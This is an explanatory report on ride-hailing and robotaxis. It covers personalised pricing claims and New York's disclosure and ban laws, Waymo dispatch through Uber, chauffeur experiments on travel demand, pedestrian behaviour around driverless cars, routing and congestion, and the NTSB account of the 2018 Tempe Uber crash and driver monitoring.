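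Across 30 routes, the median difference between the highest and lowest fares was 42.4%, according to BGR's *Uber And Lyft Surge Pricing Is Affecting Some Users More*. Two volunteers picked at random would usually have seen a smaller difference, because this figure compares the extremes on each route. In Florida, one volunteer saw a "discounted" fare of $89.05, and a minute later another saw an undiscounted fare of $65.95 for the same route.

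WSOC-TV's *Same ride, different price* reports that the companies blamed the market and the test itself. Lyft said that dozens of people checking one route could have pushed up demand for it. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist who had audited both companies' pricing for San Francisco, doubted that a few dozen people could have had such a dramatic effect on those routes. Uber said its prices change "nearly every second", so nobody could make sure that two requests happened at the same time. But on nearly every route at least some of the volunteers got exactly the same price, which is hard to explain if prices change that often.

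These objections weaken the companies' explanation, but they don't establish that the software priced people individually. Jalopnik's *Here's What Consumer Reports Found Out When It Looked Into Uber's AI* notes that the investigation found no concrete evidence that either company charges people according to traits such as gender or politics. The companies might, for instance, have been testing different prices on random groups of riders. A better test would have the same accounts check many routes over several weeks. If the same people kept getting the higher fares, the cause would probably be something about them or their phones. Personal pricing would look much less likely if the higher fares went to different people at random each time.

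Uber and Lyft deny personalising base fares, but both acknowledge personalising promotions, such as offers to customers who haven't used the app for a while. Two riders with the same base fare can therefore still pay different prices because of their records with the company. If both have a $30 base fare and only one gets $6 off, one pays $30 and the other pays $24. Uber also says it does not use "rider-specific behavioral characteristics" for base fares or promotions, but that does not rule out using the behaviour of larger groups of customers.

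Some of the suspicion comes from the companies' patents. Lyft's patents describe a score for a person's willingness to pay a higher fare. Uber's describe models that use how quickly and accurately someone types an address, how fast they walk and the angle of their phone. But companies patent many methods they never use, so the patents don't prove that Lyft or Uber uses these.

There is even less evidence for the claim that fares rise when a phone's battery is low. In Wyoming Public Media's *Rideshare companies use AI to tap Colorado riders and drivers* (2026), Rachel Dempsey of the advocacy group Towards Justice says only that companies "could potentially" be using battery level. A New York City Council statement in Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* presents the practice as fact, attributing the claim to an unnamed economist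 who had worked for a ride-share company.

The dispute over crossed-out prices should be easier to settle. Consumer Reports concluded that some of the higher "original" fares were never real starting prices. Uber says some are "historical" comparisons rather than discounts, and both companies deny offering fictitious discounts. Their own records would show whether riders had recently paid the crossed-out fare for that trip. The crossed-out price matters because the rider has nothing else on the screen to judge an upfront fare by. A rider who sees $80 crossed out beside $60 may not check whether a rival is charging $50.

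### New York's disclosure rule and proposed ban

Since 10 November 2025, businesses in New York that set prices using customers' personal data have had to display a notice beside the price. Fenwick's *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny* gives the wording as "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The law does not ban such pricing. According to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Countdown to Data Privacy Day 2026*, ride-hailing companies are exempt from the notice if they use location data solely to calculate a fare from mileage and trip duration. A fare that also used a rider's past trips would seem to fall outside the exemption.

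Even where the notice appears, it is of limited use to someone who needs a ride. She learns that the company used personal data, but not which data or whether using it raised her fare. To act on the notice, she would have to compare prices, which she could have done without it.

New York's legislature went further on 4 June 2026 by passing the One Fair Price Act, which would ban companies from using personal data to set individual prices. EPIC's *New York Becomes Third State to Pass Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026) says that Maryland and Connecticut had already passed bans. The New York bill would still allow dynamic pricing that doesn't use personal data, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until 31 December to act on it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). The New York City Council also voted 44 to 5 for a similar citywide ban, with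 penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, according to Common Dreams.

The exception for discounts may be the most important part of the state bill for ride-hailing. Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026) says the ban would not cover genuine discounts, and Uber and Lyft admit to offering personalised discounts. A company could raise everyone's base fare and then give different people different amounts off. Regulators would have to decide whether such a discount was genuine, and they would need the company's pricing records to do so.

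### How Uber assigns Waymo cars

Riders in Austin and Atlanta can get a Waymo through Uber but cannot request one directly. The Austin service began in March 2025 and initially covered 37 square miles. According to Uber's *Riders in Austin and Atlanta can now access Waymo autonomous rides* (2026), riders who request UberX, Uber Comfort or the electric version of either may get a Waymo, but those who request UberXL, UberX Share or Uber Premier will not.

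In these two cities, riders can improve their chances of getting a Waymo by selecting "get more Waymo rides" in the app's settings. If the software matches a rider with a Waymo, the app shows an offer, and the rider has to press "Accept ride" before the car sets off. The rider can switch to an ordinary ride instead, and the Waymo costs no extra, according to Fox Business' *Uber offering driverless rides in major Texas city*. Waymo gives priority to requests close to an available car and does not guarantee a match, so a rider with the setting on may still get a human driver.

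The extra tap slightly discourages riders from accepting a robotaxi, since they don't have to give special consent to a human driver. But Waymo tells riders that they need not tip, so someone who usually adds 15% to a $20 fare would save $3 by accepting the driverless car.

### What a passenger can still decide

Once in the car, a Waymo passenger can still change the drop-off point, ask the car to pull over early, or call the company's support staff. When a passenger asks to pull over, the software first looks for a suitable place to stop, so the car may not stop right away. For the same reason, it may pass the door she wanted and stop further along the street.

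A robotaxi passenger cannot set the speed, pick the lane or make the car take a gap in traffic that the software has rejected. She also cannot send it outside its operational design domain, such as to a house beyond the mapped area. A taxi passenger has no formal control over these things either, but she can ask the driver to avoid the bridge, slow down because she feels sick, or wait until her daughter has got through the front door. In a robotaxi, she can make only the requests that the designers provided for, unless a support agent can help with the rest.

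### Do people travel more when they don't have to drive?

Self-driving cars may also change how often and how far people travel. Harb, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles*, tested this by using chauffeurs in place of self-driving cars. In the summer of 2017, they gave 13 households in the San Francisco Bay Area a free chauffeur for 60 hours within one week. The chauffeur drove the household's own car and could take it on errands alone, as a self-driving car might. The researchers tracked one main participant in each household, along with the car, for that week and the weeks before and after.

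Total miles rose by 83%, from 3,344 in an average ordinary week to 6,118 in the chauffeur week. All 13 participants sent the car out without them at some point. The chauffeur drove alone for 582 of the extra miles (21%) while collecting laundry, looking for parking or driving home to wait. Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022) describe a later, larger study of Sacramento households in *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*.

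| | Bay Area, 2017 | Sacramento region, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 13 | 43 |
| Chauffeur service | 60 hours in one week | 60 hours a week, for one week (34 households) or two (9) |
| Change in vehicle miles | +83% | +60% |
| Share of the extra miles with only the chauffeur aboard | 21% | 48% |
| Change in vehicle trips | +58% | +39% |
| Change in trips after 6 pm | +88% | +20% |

With 13 households, one person can noticeably change the result. A retiree whose weekly travel rose from 117 miles to 516 accounts for 14% of the increase. Without her, the rise would have been about 74%, which is still large. Eleven of the 13 participants travelled more, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size. The participants were also unusual. All of them owned cars, nearly all had been to college, and the researchers recruited them through a Berkeley Facebook group, a neighbourhood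 network, a retirement community's newsletter and word of mouth.

A week is also too short to form habits. The retiree said at first that she wanted to use the chauffeur because she had one, but added that she had long wanted to make some of those trips. Other participants held back because they felt guilty about sending a person out with their dirty laundry. The first influence would increase trips and the second would reduce them, and the sample is too small to tell which was stronger.

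The Sacramento study improved on the pilot by tracking every car in the household. Use of the chauffeured car rose by 114%, but the households' other cars covered 53% fewer miles, so the overall increase was only 60%. That overall increase fell to 44% in one check on the effect of unusual trips. Empty trips accounted for over half of the extra miles according to the study's summary, but 47.5% according to its detailed results. Another 6.1% came from trips that carried only children, friends or relatives from outside the household.

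Public transport trips fell by about 70%, although only nine households had used public transport in ordinary weeks. Elderly participants increased their vehicle miles by 121%, and a disabled participant who had depended on public transport halved a one-hour commute. These participants were making trips that had been difficult or impossible before, so a policy that discouraged all extra miles would take away some of the clearest benefits.

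Both experiments imitate owning a self-driving car rather than hailing one. The households paid for fuel and parking but not for the driver, so an extra trip was cheap. A robotaxi passenger pays a fare each time and can't send the car home to avoid a parking fee. Waymo's ride counts don't show how its passengers' travel has changed, because a robotaxi trip might replace a bus trip, an Uber ride or an evening at home. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after robotaxis reached their city, and compare them with similar people in a city without any.

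## How do other road users and traffic respond?

Unlike riders and drivers, who choose to use ride apps, pedestrians, cyclists and other motorists encounter the cars on the street without choosing to. They adapt to the cars too, and how they adapt affects everyone's travel time across town.

### The pedestrian's game

Most drivers would stop for someone waiting at a crosswalk without a traffic light, but pedestrians often wait even when they have the right of way, because the next driver might be drunk or looking at a phone. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyze how this changes when software drives the car. It compares the encounter to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The pedestrian usually gives way because she has far more to lose from a collision.

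Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 point by crossing now and loses 10,000 if a car hits her. If *p* is the chance that the car fails to stop, stepping out gains her (1 − *p*) − 10,000*p* points on average. This is positive only if *p* is below about 1 in 10,000, and she may well think the chance is higher than that with a human driver. If she knows that a driverless car always brakes for people, *p* is close to zero, and she gains by stepping out whenever the car has room to stop.

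In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a shorter account of the argument, Millard-Ball expects the cars to lose so much time in dense city centres that some trips shift to walking and cycling. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him comparing the passenger's experience to driving down a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". Cities could keep traffic moving by removing crosswalks, fencing off the pavements and fining jaywalkers, or they could give more streets to pedestrians and move drop-offs to the edge of commercial districts.

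The argument depends on pedestrians recognising automated cars. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that Millard-Ball accepts people may keep waiting to cross as long as human drivers share the road. The argument also depends on automated cars continuing to yield, which a company can change through its software.

### What people do in front of a driverless car

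Researchers first tested pedestrians' reactions by hiding the driver. For *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016), a man disguised as a car seat drove around Stanford University in a car with sensors on its roof and "Stanford Autonomous Car" on its doors. The team filmed 67 pedestrians and cyclists and interviewed 30, of whom 26 believed the car was driving itself. Only two of the 67 clearly went out of their way to avoid passing in front of it, both on a day when the driver was stopping late and then briefly starting again as people were about to cross.

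In *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) repeated the test at the University of Nottingham with 520 pedestrians and a car with no visible driver. Nearly all of the pedestrians crossed in front of the car, and over 80% kept up their pace. The researchers counted 47 gestures of thanks.

Both studies are good evidence that people can cross without making eye contact with a driver, but much weaker evidence about whether people take advantage of a cautious car. The Nottingham car gave way to everyone, so nobody had to force it to stop, and neither team ran the same car with its driver visible for comparison. Most of the pedestrians were probably seeing such a car for the first time, while Millard-Ball's prediction concerns people who have learned from experience that it will stop. There are hints of that learning. One Nottingham respondent had seen the car earlier and was curious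 whether it would stop, and Large and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people harassed a "driverless" car or played with it to test its sensors.

Pedestrians may become more cautious around automated vehicles. *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019) describes an experiment with a dummy steering wheel in which many pedestrians said they would not cross in front of a driverless car because nothing confirmed that it had detected them. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) finds no consensus on whether people cross differently in front of automated cars. It also notes that researchers keep speeds low in real-world tests for safety, so the results may not apply to faster roads.

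Real robotaxis have since weakened the assumption that the car always yields. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025), a Waymo manager said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars become disruptive. He called the change necessary for expanding in San Francisco. The article also quotes Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian who was caught off guard when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had cleared its front.

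In the game's terms, Waymo has raised the pedestrian's estimate of *p*. Its cars don't have to hit anyone to do this, since a small doubt is enough to keep most people on the kerb. Passengers get faster rides because people on foot wait more. But one journalist's crossings and one man's surprise can't show how often Waymos fail to yield or whether human drivers do any better, which would require counting both at the same crosswalks.

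### Displays that show what a car intends

Pedestrians generally judge a car's speed, distance and gaps first, then look for an explicit signal to confirm their judgment, according to *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025). When a car stops further back from the crosswalk, they are more likely to believe it is yielding and to start crossing, according to *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026). A company can therefore influence whether pedestrians cross through the way its cars brake. *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (2019) tested this idea with a range of approaches, some designed to discourage crossing.

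External displays add an explicit signal. Waymo (2024) shows icons on its cars' roof sensor domes to tell pedestrians that the car is yielding, and researchers have tried text, moving lights, faces and paths projected onto the ground. Large and colleagues report a general consensus that a display should describe what the car is doing ("giving way") and not tell people to cross. This seems right, because whether it is safe to cross depends on the whole road, and the display can only reliably indicate what its own car is doing.

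*eHMI for All* (2026) tested displays in virtual reality with pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, and found that they raised the average trust score from 2.97 to 3.72 and the average score for understanding from 3.11 to 3.93. The results on a real street were less impressive. Of the 43 people in the Nottingham survey who had been waiting to cross, 25 hadn't realised before crossing that the car had a display, and only 10 said it had influenced their decision. People looked longer at a display with a smiling face, 2.9 seconds on average against 1.9 with no display. But they also took longer to cross in front of it, 8.5 seconds against 7.6, partly because some stopped to take photographs, so it isn't obvious that the display makes anyone safer.

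*Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025) found that projecting the car's path onto the ground increased trust overall, but nine participants struggled to read the projection quickly when the car changed what it was doing, which is when they most needed it. Without any projection, however, some people mistook a yielding car for a broken one.

Displays could also make people trust a car too much. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) warns that over-trust can lead to complacency and risky behaviour. Suppose a robotaxi stops in the near lane and shows that it is giving way, but blocks a pedestrian's view of a human-driven car approaching in the next lane. The message is accurate, but a pedestrian who takes it to mean that the road is clear could step in front of the second car. A pedestrian could make a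 similar mistake if the message was meant for someone across the street.

Higher trust scores are not enough to show that a display works, since they would also rise if people trusted it when they shouldn't. A better experiment would sometimes show a wrong message, or hide a second car behind the first, and record who stepped into the road.

### When everyone takes the fastest route

Software also affects residents by sending cars down their streets. Suppose a thousand drivers are making the same journey. The highway always takes 20 minutes, while a local road takes 10 + *x*/100 minutes, where *x* is the number of cars on it.

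| Cars on the local road | Minutes by local road | Minutes by highway | Average for all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 13 | 20 | 17.9 |
| 500 | 15 | 20 | 17.5 |
| 800 | 18 | 20 | 18.4 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

When 1,000 drivers can choose between a local road and another route, the local road is faster unless they all use it. If each driver takes the fastest route, they all end up on the local road and save no time. Sending 500 each way halves the traffic on the local road and cuts the average journey from 20 minutes to 17.5. Half the drivers save 5 minutes, and nobody's journey gets longer.

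The drivers' total travel time is *x*(10 + *x*/100) + 20(1,000 − *x*) minutes, which is lowest when *x* is 500. Each car that joins the local road adds a hundredth of a minute to the journey of every other car there. When 500 cars are on it, one more driver spends about 15 minutes driving and adds about 5 minutes to the others' combined time, for a total equal to the 20 minutes she would have spent on the highway. Any further cars add more to the group's total time than they would by taking the highway.

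Navigation apps can make this problem worse by telling everyone about the shortcut. If only 300 drivers know about the local road, the average trip takes 17.9 minutes. An app that tells 200 more drivers shortens it slightly, but one that tells everyone raises it to 20 minutes. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar pattern in a traffic simulation, where navigation services could increase travel times and carbon dioxide emissions once enough drivers used them. It also describes how, in 2017, Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent drivers off congested highways and onto the narrow, hilly streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, and residents couldn't get out of their driveways.

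The better split is hard to maintain, because a driver on the highway could save nearly 5 minutes by switching to the local road. If her app kept her on the highway, she would move to a rival app that offered the faster route. A toll on the local road would remove the incentive to switch if drivers considered it equal to 5 minutes of their time. Drivers could also take turns, each using the local road every other day.

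A robotaxi company chooses its cars' routes, so it could split them between the two roads without persuading anyone, but it would have little reason to. Suppose it runs 100 of the thousand cars and everyone else is on the local road. Its passengers' total travel time is lowest if it sends 50 cars down each road, which saves them 25 minutes in total and saves the other 900 drivers 450 minutes. Only a company with a large share of the traffic would keep most of the benefit. These calculations leave out the people who live on the local road, who would probably prefer fewer than 500 cars.

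### Ride-hailing and congestion in San Francisco

Uber and Lyft once said they would reduce congestion, for example by getting people to share rides or give up their cars. *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (Erhardt, Roy and colleagues, 2019) tested this in San Francisco by comparing 2010, when there was almost no ride-hailing, with 2016, when it accounted for 15% of vehicle trips within the city.

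The companies did not publish their trips, so the researchers used data from a team that had recorded the positions of available cars in the two companies' apps every five seconds for six weeks. A car disappeared from the data when its driver accepted a ride and reappeared after the drop-off, which gave the rough start and end of each trip. The researchers matched these trips to individual stretches of road and added vehicle speeds from GPS data. They then used the city's travel model to estimate how much traffic would have grown without the two companies, given that San Francisco had gained about 71,000 residents and 158,000 jobs.

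| Change from 2010 to 2016 | Estimate without ride-hailing | With ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles | +7% | +13% |
| Hours of delay | +22% | +62% |
| Average speed | −4% | −13% |

On these estimates, ride-hailing caused about 64% of the added delay but less than half of the added mileage. Delay rises faster than mileage because an extra car slows traffic more on a busy street than on an empty one. Each ride-hailing car replaced only about 0.3 of another car. Stopping for passengers added to the delay, since a pick-up or drop-off on a major road disrupted the kerb lane for an estimated 145 seconds, though getting in or out takes only about a minute.

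Representatives of Uber argued that growth in freight deliveries or tourism might explain the increase in congestion. Tourism is the weaker explanation, since Erhardt and colleagues calculate that the visitors their model missed would have added at most 1% to trips within the city, many of them on foot or by public transport. They had no data to rule out a surge in deliveries from online shopping, but they reply that congestion grew more than expected on the streets, and at the times of day, with the most ride-hailing. That makes a citywide trend an unlikely cause, but delivery vans may have crowded the same downtown streets at the same hours.

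The San Francisco County Transportation Authority funded the study by Erhardt and colleagues and employed three of the six researchers. An earlier study of American cities found that congestion fell after Uber arrived. It recorded only whether Uber operated in a metropolitan area, not how many trips people took or where, so the San Francisco study is the better test, though it covers only one dense city with good public transport.

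Robotaxis could repeat this pattern. The University of Kentucky's *Uber, Lyft Contributing to Congestion in Major US City* quotes Erhardt calling ride-hailing a "leading indicator" of the move to automated vehicles. In 2016, about 20% of ride-hailing miles in San Francisco were out of service, compared with nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California. The real gap is probably smaller, because cars disappeared from the 2016 data once they were heading to a pick-up, while Waymo's figure covers all driving without a rider.

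### Learning from behaviour the software has changed

Navigation software bases its suggestions on travel times, which depend partly on drivers who followed its earlier suggestions. Pedreschi and colleagues call this a feedback loop. People's choices become training data, the trained system influences their next choices, and those choices are used in the next round of training. They focus mainly on recommendation software and treat autonomous driving as a separate kind of tool, but their account fits dispatch systems well.

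Ride-hailing software that treats bookings as demand can lengthen waits where they are already long. Suppose 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods want a ride on Friday night. In the first, cars are close by and 90 people book. In the second, waits are long and only 50 book. The software will then encourage fewer drivers to go to the second neighbourhood the following Friday. Waits will get longer, and perhaps only 40 people will book, so the forecast of low demand will look accurate even though 100 people still want a ride. Pedreschi and colleagues warn that this could happen in poor and Black neighbourhoods, but they don't measure it.

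A platform could check by sending extra cars to the second neighbourhood for a few weeks, whatever the forecast, and seeing whether bookings rose. Outsiders would find the loop much harder to detect because they would need to know what the software recommended, how people responded and when the company retrained it. Most of the data available to researchers covers only people's choices.

Pedestrians and robotaxi companies could also keep adjusting to each other's behavior at crosswalks. If pedestrians learn that robotaxis stop and step out more often, a company may respond by making its cars more assertive. Pedestrians would then become warier, and the data on their earlier behavior would be out of date. This is speculative, but if it happens, a company would need to keep studying how people behave around its cars.

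### What say do people outside the car have?

Riders can choose not to use robotaxis, but pedestrians can't opt out of encountering them. Pedestrians don't individually consent to human drivers either, but the public has a collective say over those drivers through traffic law and licensing rules. Asking how much influence people on the street have over the rules for automated cars is therefore more useful than asking whether each person has agreed to share the road with them.

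Even the hidden-driver experiments began without pedestrians' consent. At Stanford, interviewers explained the study and asked for consent only after the encounter, and some people hurried off before hearing the explanation. The Nottingham team didn't specifically tell pedestrians that it was filming them. Both teams at least needed their universities' approval. Waymo tests pedestrians' reactions on a much larger scale when it makes its cars more assertive. Schreiber learned of the change while walking in front of a Waymo car.

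California has a formal way to object. Waymo's Advice Letter 0004, the filing for its updated passenger safety plan, allowed 20 days for responses and protests (written objections). Objectors had to email the regulator and send Waymo a copy the same day. A city or campaign group that follows such filings could do this easily, but a resident who had never heard of the letter would probably miss the deadline.

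Some residents have protested more directly. In San Francisco in 2023, activists placed traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars, which stopped the cars until somebody removed the cones. The tactic works because the car won't move when its software detects something wrong, the same caution that Millard-Ball's pedestrian relies on. It is cheap, does no damage, and lets someone with no formal role stop a car. But it can strand a passenger or block a bus, and the activists could use it without asking whether their neighbours wanted the service.

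Voting is slower but also gives a say to people who never use the cars. After the congestion findings, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Our latest research on ride-hail vehicles and congestion* mentioned plans for a ballot measure to tax ride-hailing trips. A tax can reduce the number of cars on the street, but it doesn't give voters control over how they behave when someone steps into a crosswalk.

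## Can a person in the car supervise a system that drives?

Paid safety drivers and owners using driver assistance both have to notice when the software is about to make a mistake and take over in time. To do this, they have to stay alert through long stretches in which nothing goes wrong, and people are poor at that.

### Why better software makes supervision harder

The problem is older than automated cars. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described it in industrial plants, where computers had taken over routine control and human operators handled anything abnormal. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then rely on a person for the cases they couldn't automate. Bainbridge cited laboratory evidence that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. The operator also gets out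 of practice. She has to take over when something unusual is happening, which requires more skill than routine work did, and she must first work out what state the plant is in.

Trust makes supervision worse. When a system rarely fails, people monitor it poorly, which psychologists call "automation complacency." Even a well-rested person can become complacent simply by learning from experience. A driver who has watched her car stop correctly at a thousand red lights has good evidence that it will stop at the next one. Looking away for two seconds has never caused her a problem, so she does it again, perhaps for longer.

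Roads give a driver more to look at than dials give a plant operator, so experiments with dull displays may overstate how quickly a driver's attention fades. But a driver may have only two or three seconds to respond to a problem, while a plant operator often has minutes to diagnose a fault. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, may require the most investment in training that person, but carmakers sell driver assistance to people who have had no such training.

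### How long it takes to take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly people resume driving. Most of the experiments used simulators. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. A car at 70 mph covers about 280 feet in 2.7 seconds.

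People took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the experiment, and when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration. Holding a phone or doing something else that needed their eyes slowed them down. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

These averages can easily mislead a designer. In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang point out that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the mean, and that collisions come from those outliers. If a car gives 5 seconds' warning and 95 drivers in 100 respond within 3 seconds, the average looks comfortable, but the other five may crash.

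The studies also measured how soon people acted, but someone can grab the wheel quickly and still steer the wrong way. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, notes that drivers with more time available generally take longer to take over and perform better, presumably because they use the time to look around.

The figures apply most directly to Level 3, where the system prompts the driver to take over. At Level 2 she may get no prompt, because software that misreads a junction doesn't detect its own mistake. She has to spot the mistake herself before the 2.7 seconds begin.

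### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system, and one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

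| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car and operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, outside the SUV's path | The SUV is travelling at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No reaction |
| 3.9 | A vehicle moving along the next lane | The SUV comes out of a curve onto a straight road |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | No reaction |
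| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still | No reaction |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the SUV's lane | The software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the SUV's path | The software holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | Unchanged | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Unchanged | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Unchanged | Vasquez turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

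The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software couldn't predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew people did this, since it trained its operators to watch for them.

The braking rules then used up most of the remaining time. Engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software waited one second after detecting an emergency to check the hazard or let the operator act. It did not alert her when that second began. If the hardest braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the crash after the wait, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, rather than braking that hard to soften the impact.

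The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its own system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran those simulations itself and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, although a British test with a real car and a dummy gave broadly similar results.

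### What the operator could have done

NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start braking. The road was lit, and nothing blocked the view. Vasquez could have taken control at any moment by touching the brake or turning the wheel.

Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* identifies the show as *The Voice*, based on police findings. Vasquez told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records show no interaction. Her lawyers later argued that she had been listening to the show and checking work messages on another phone.

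The investigators called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. This seems right, but her attention doesn't seem to have faded gradually over a dull shift. She had put the phone in place before setting off, and her longest look down, 26.5 seconds, came about 15 minutes after she reached public roads. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, and a likelier explanation is what she had learned from the 73 times she had already completed this route in automated mode.

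Uber had several ways to prevent this and used few of them. Until the autumn of 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and another to log events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after somebody reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine, so it knew about the problem before Herzberg died. The NTSB found no evidence that anybody had reviewed a recording of Vasquez, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

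The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, overseeing its operators weakly and failing to deal with their complacency. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing causes.

### Who took the blame?

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber as a company, which had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

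Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". Her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people blame an accident on a human who had only limited control over an automated system. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

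The Tempe crash fits this description only in part. Vasquez could have stopped the car and had a clear duty to watch the road, but she chose to stream a television show. Blaming her would have been much less reasonable if the software had swerved into Herzberg with half a second's notice.

Vasquez deserved some blame, but that doesn't settle how much Uber deserved. Another operator from the same programme might have been watching that night, but with hundreds of operators working alone for months, one of them would probably have looked down at the wrong moment eventually. Uber chose the staffing, the braking delay and the rate of camera checks, and no operator could change any of them. The crumple zone therefore describes well how the criminal case divided responsibility, but it gives little reason to think Vasquez had none.

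The idea also applies badly to the NTSB's investigation, which examined Uber at length and made no recommendation about Vasquez. Unlike a criminal court, which has to decide whether a particular defendant broke the law, accident investigators can look for ways to prevent the next death, and here that mostly meant changing how Uber ran its tests.

### How a car checks that its driver is watching

Uber's camera recorded Vasquez but didn't alert her. Driver monitoring systems in consumer cars respond while the person is still driving, usually in several stages.

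The oldest method detects hands on the wheel by measuring torque, the small twisting force they apply. This is cheap, but a driver can hold the wheel while staring at her phone, and some owners have hung weights on the wheel to imitate a hand. False warnings are also common, because a driver who is watching the road may rest her hands too lightly for the system to detect.

A camera pointed at the driver gives more direct evidence of attention. It usually uses infrared light so that it works at night, and software estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing. Hats and sunglasses can interfere. Even a perfect camera would show only where the driver is looking, and people can look at the road while thinking about something else.

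If the system classifies the driver as inattentive, it starts a timer. It typically shows a message first, then adds a sound or vibration. If she still doesn't respond, some cars slow down, turn on the hazard lights and eventually stop. The last stage is a lockout, in which the driver can't turn driver assistance back on for the rest of the trip or longer. A lockout gives the driver a reason to respond to the earlier warnings, though it can't help with a hazard that is already in front of the car.

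The length of the timer matters because a car at 70 mph travels more than 1,000 feet in 10 seconds. In the last three minutes before the Tempe crash, Vasquez looked down 23 times, and her longest glance lasted 6.9 seconds. A system that warned only after 10 continuous seconds of looking away would have given no warning in those minutes. It would have caught her 26.5-second glance earlier in the trip, and a lockout then could have prevented the crash. A system that tracked how often she looked away, as well as for how long, would have been a better safeguard.

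### Ratings, and what drivers learn from warnings

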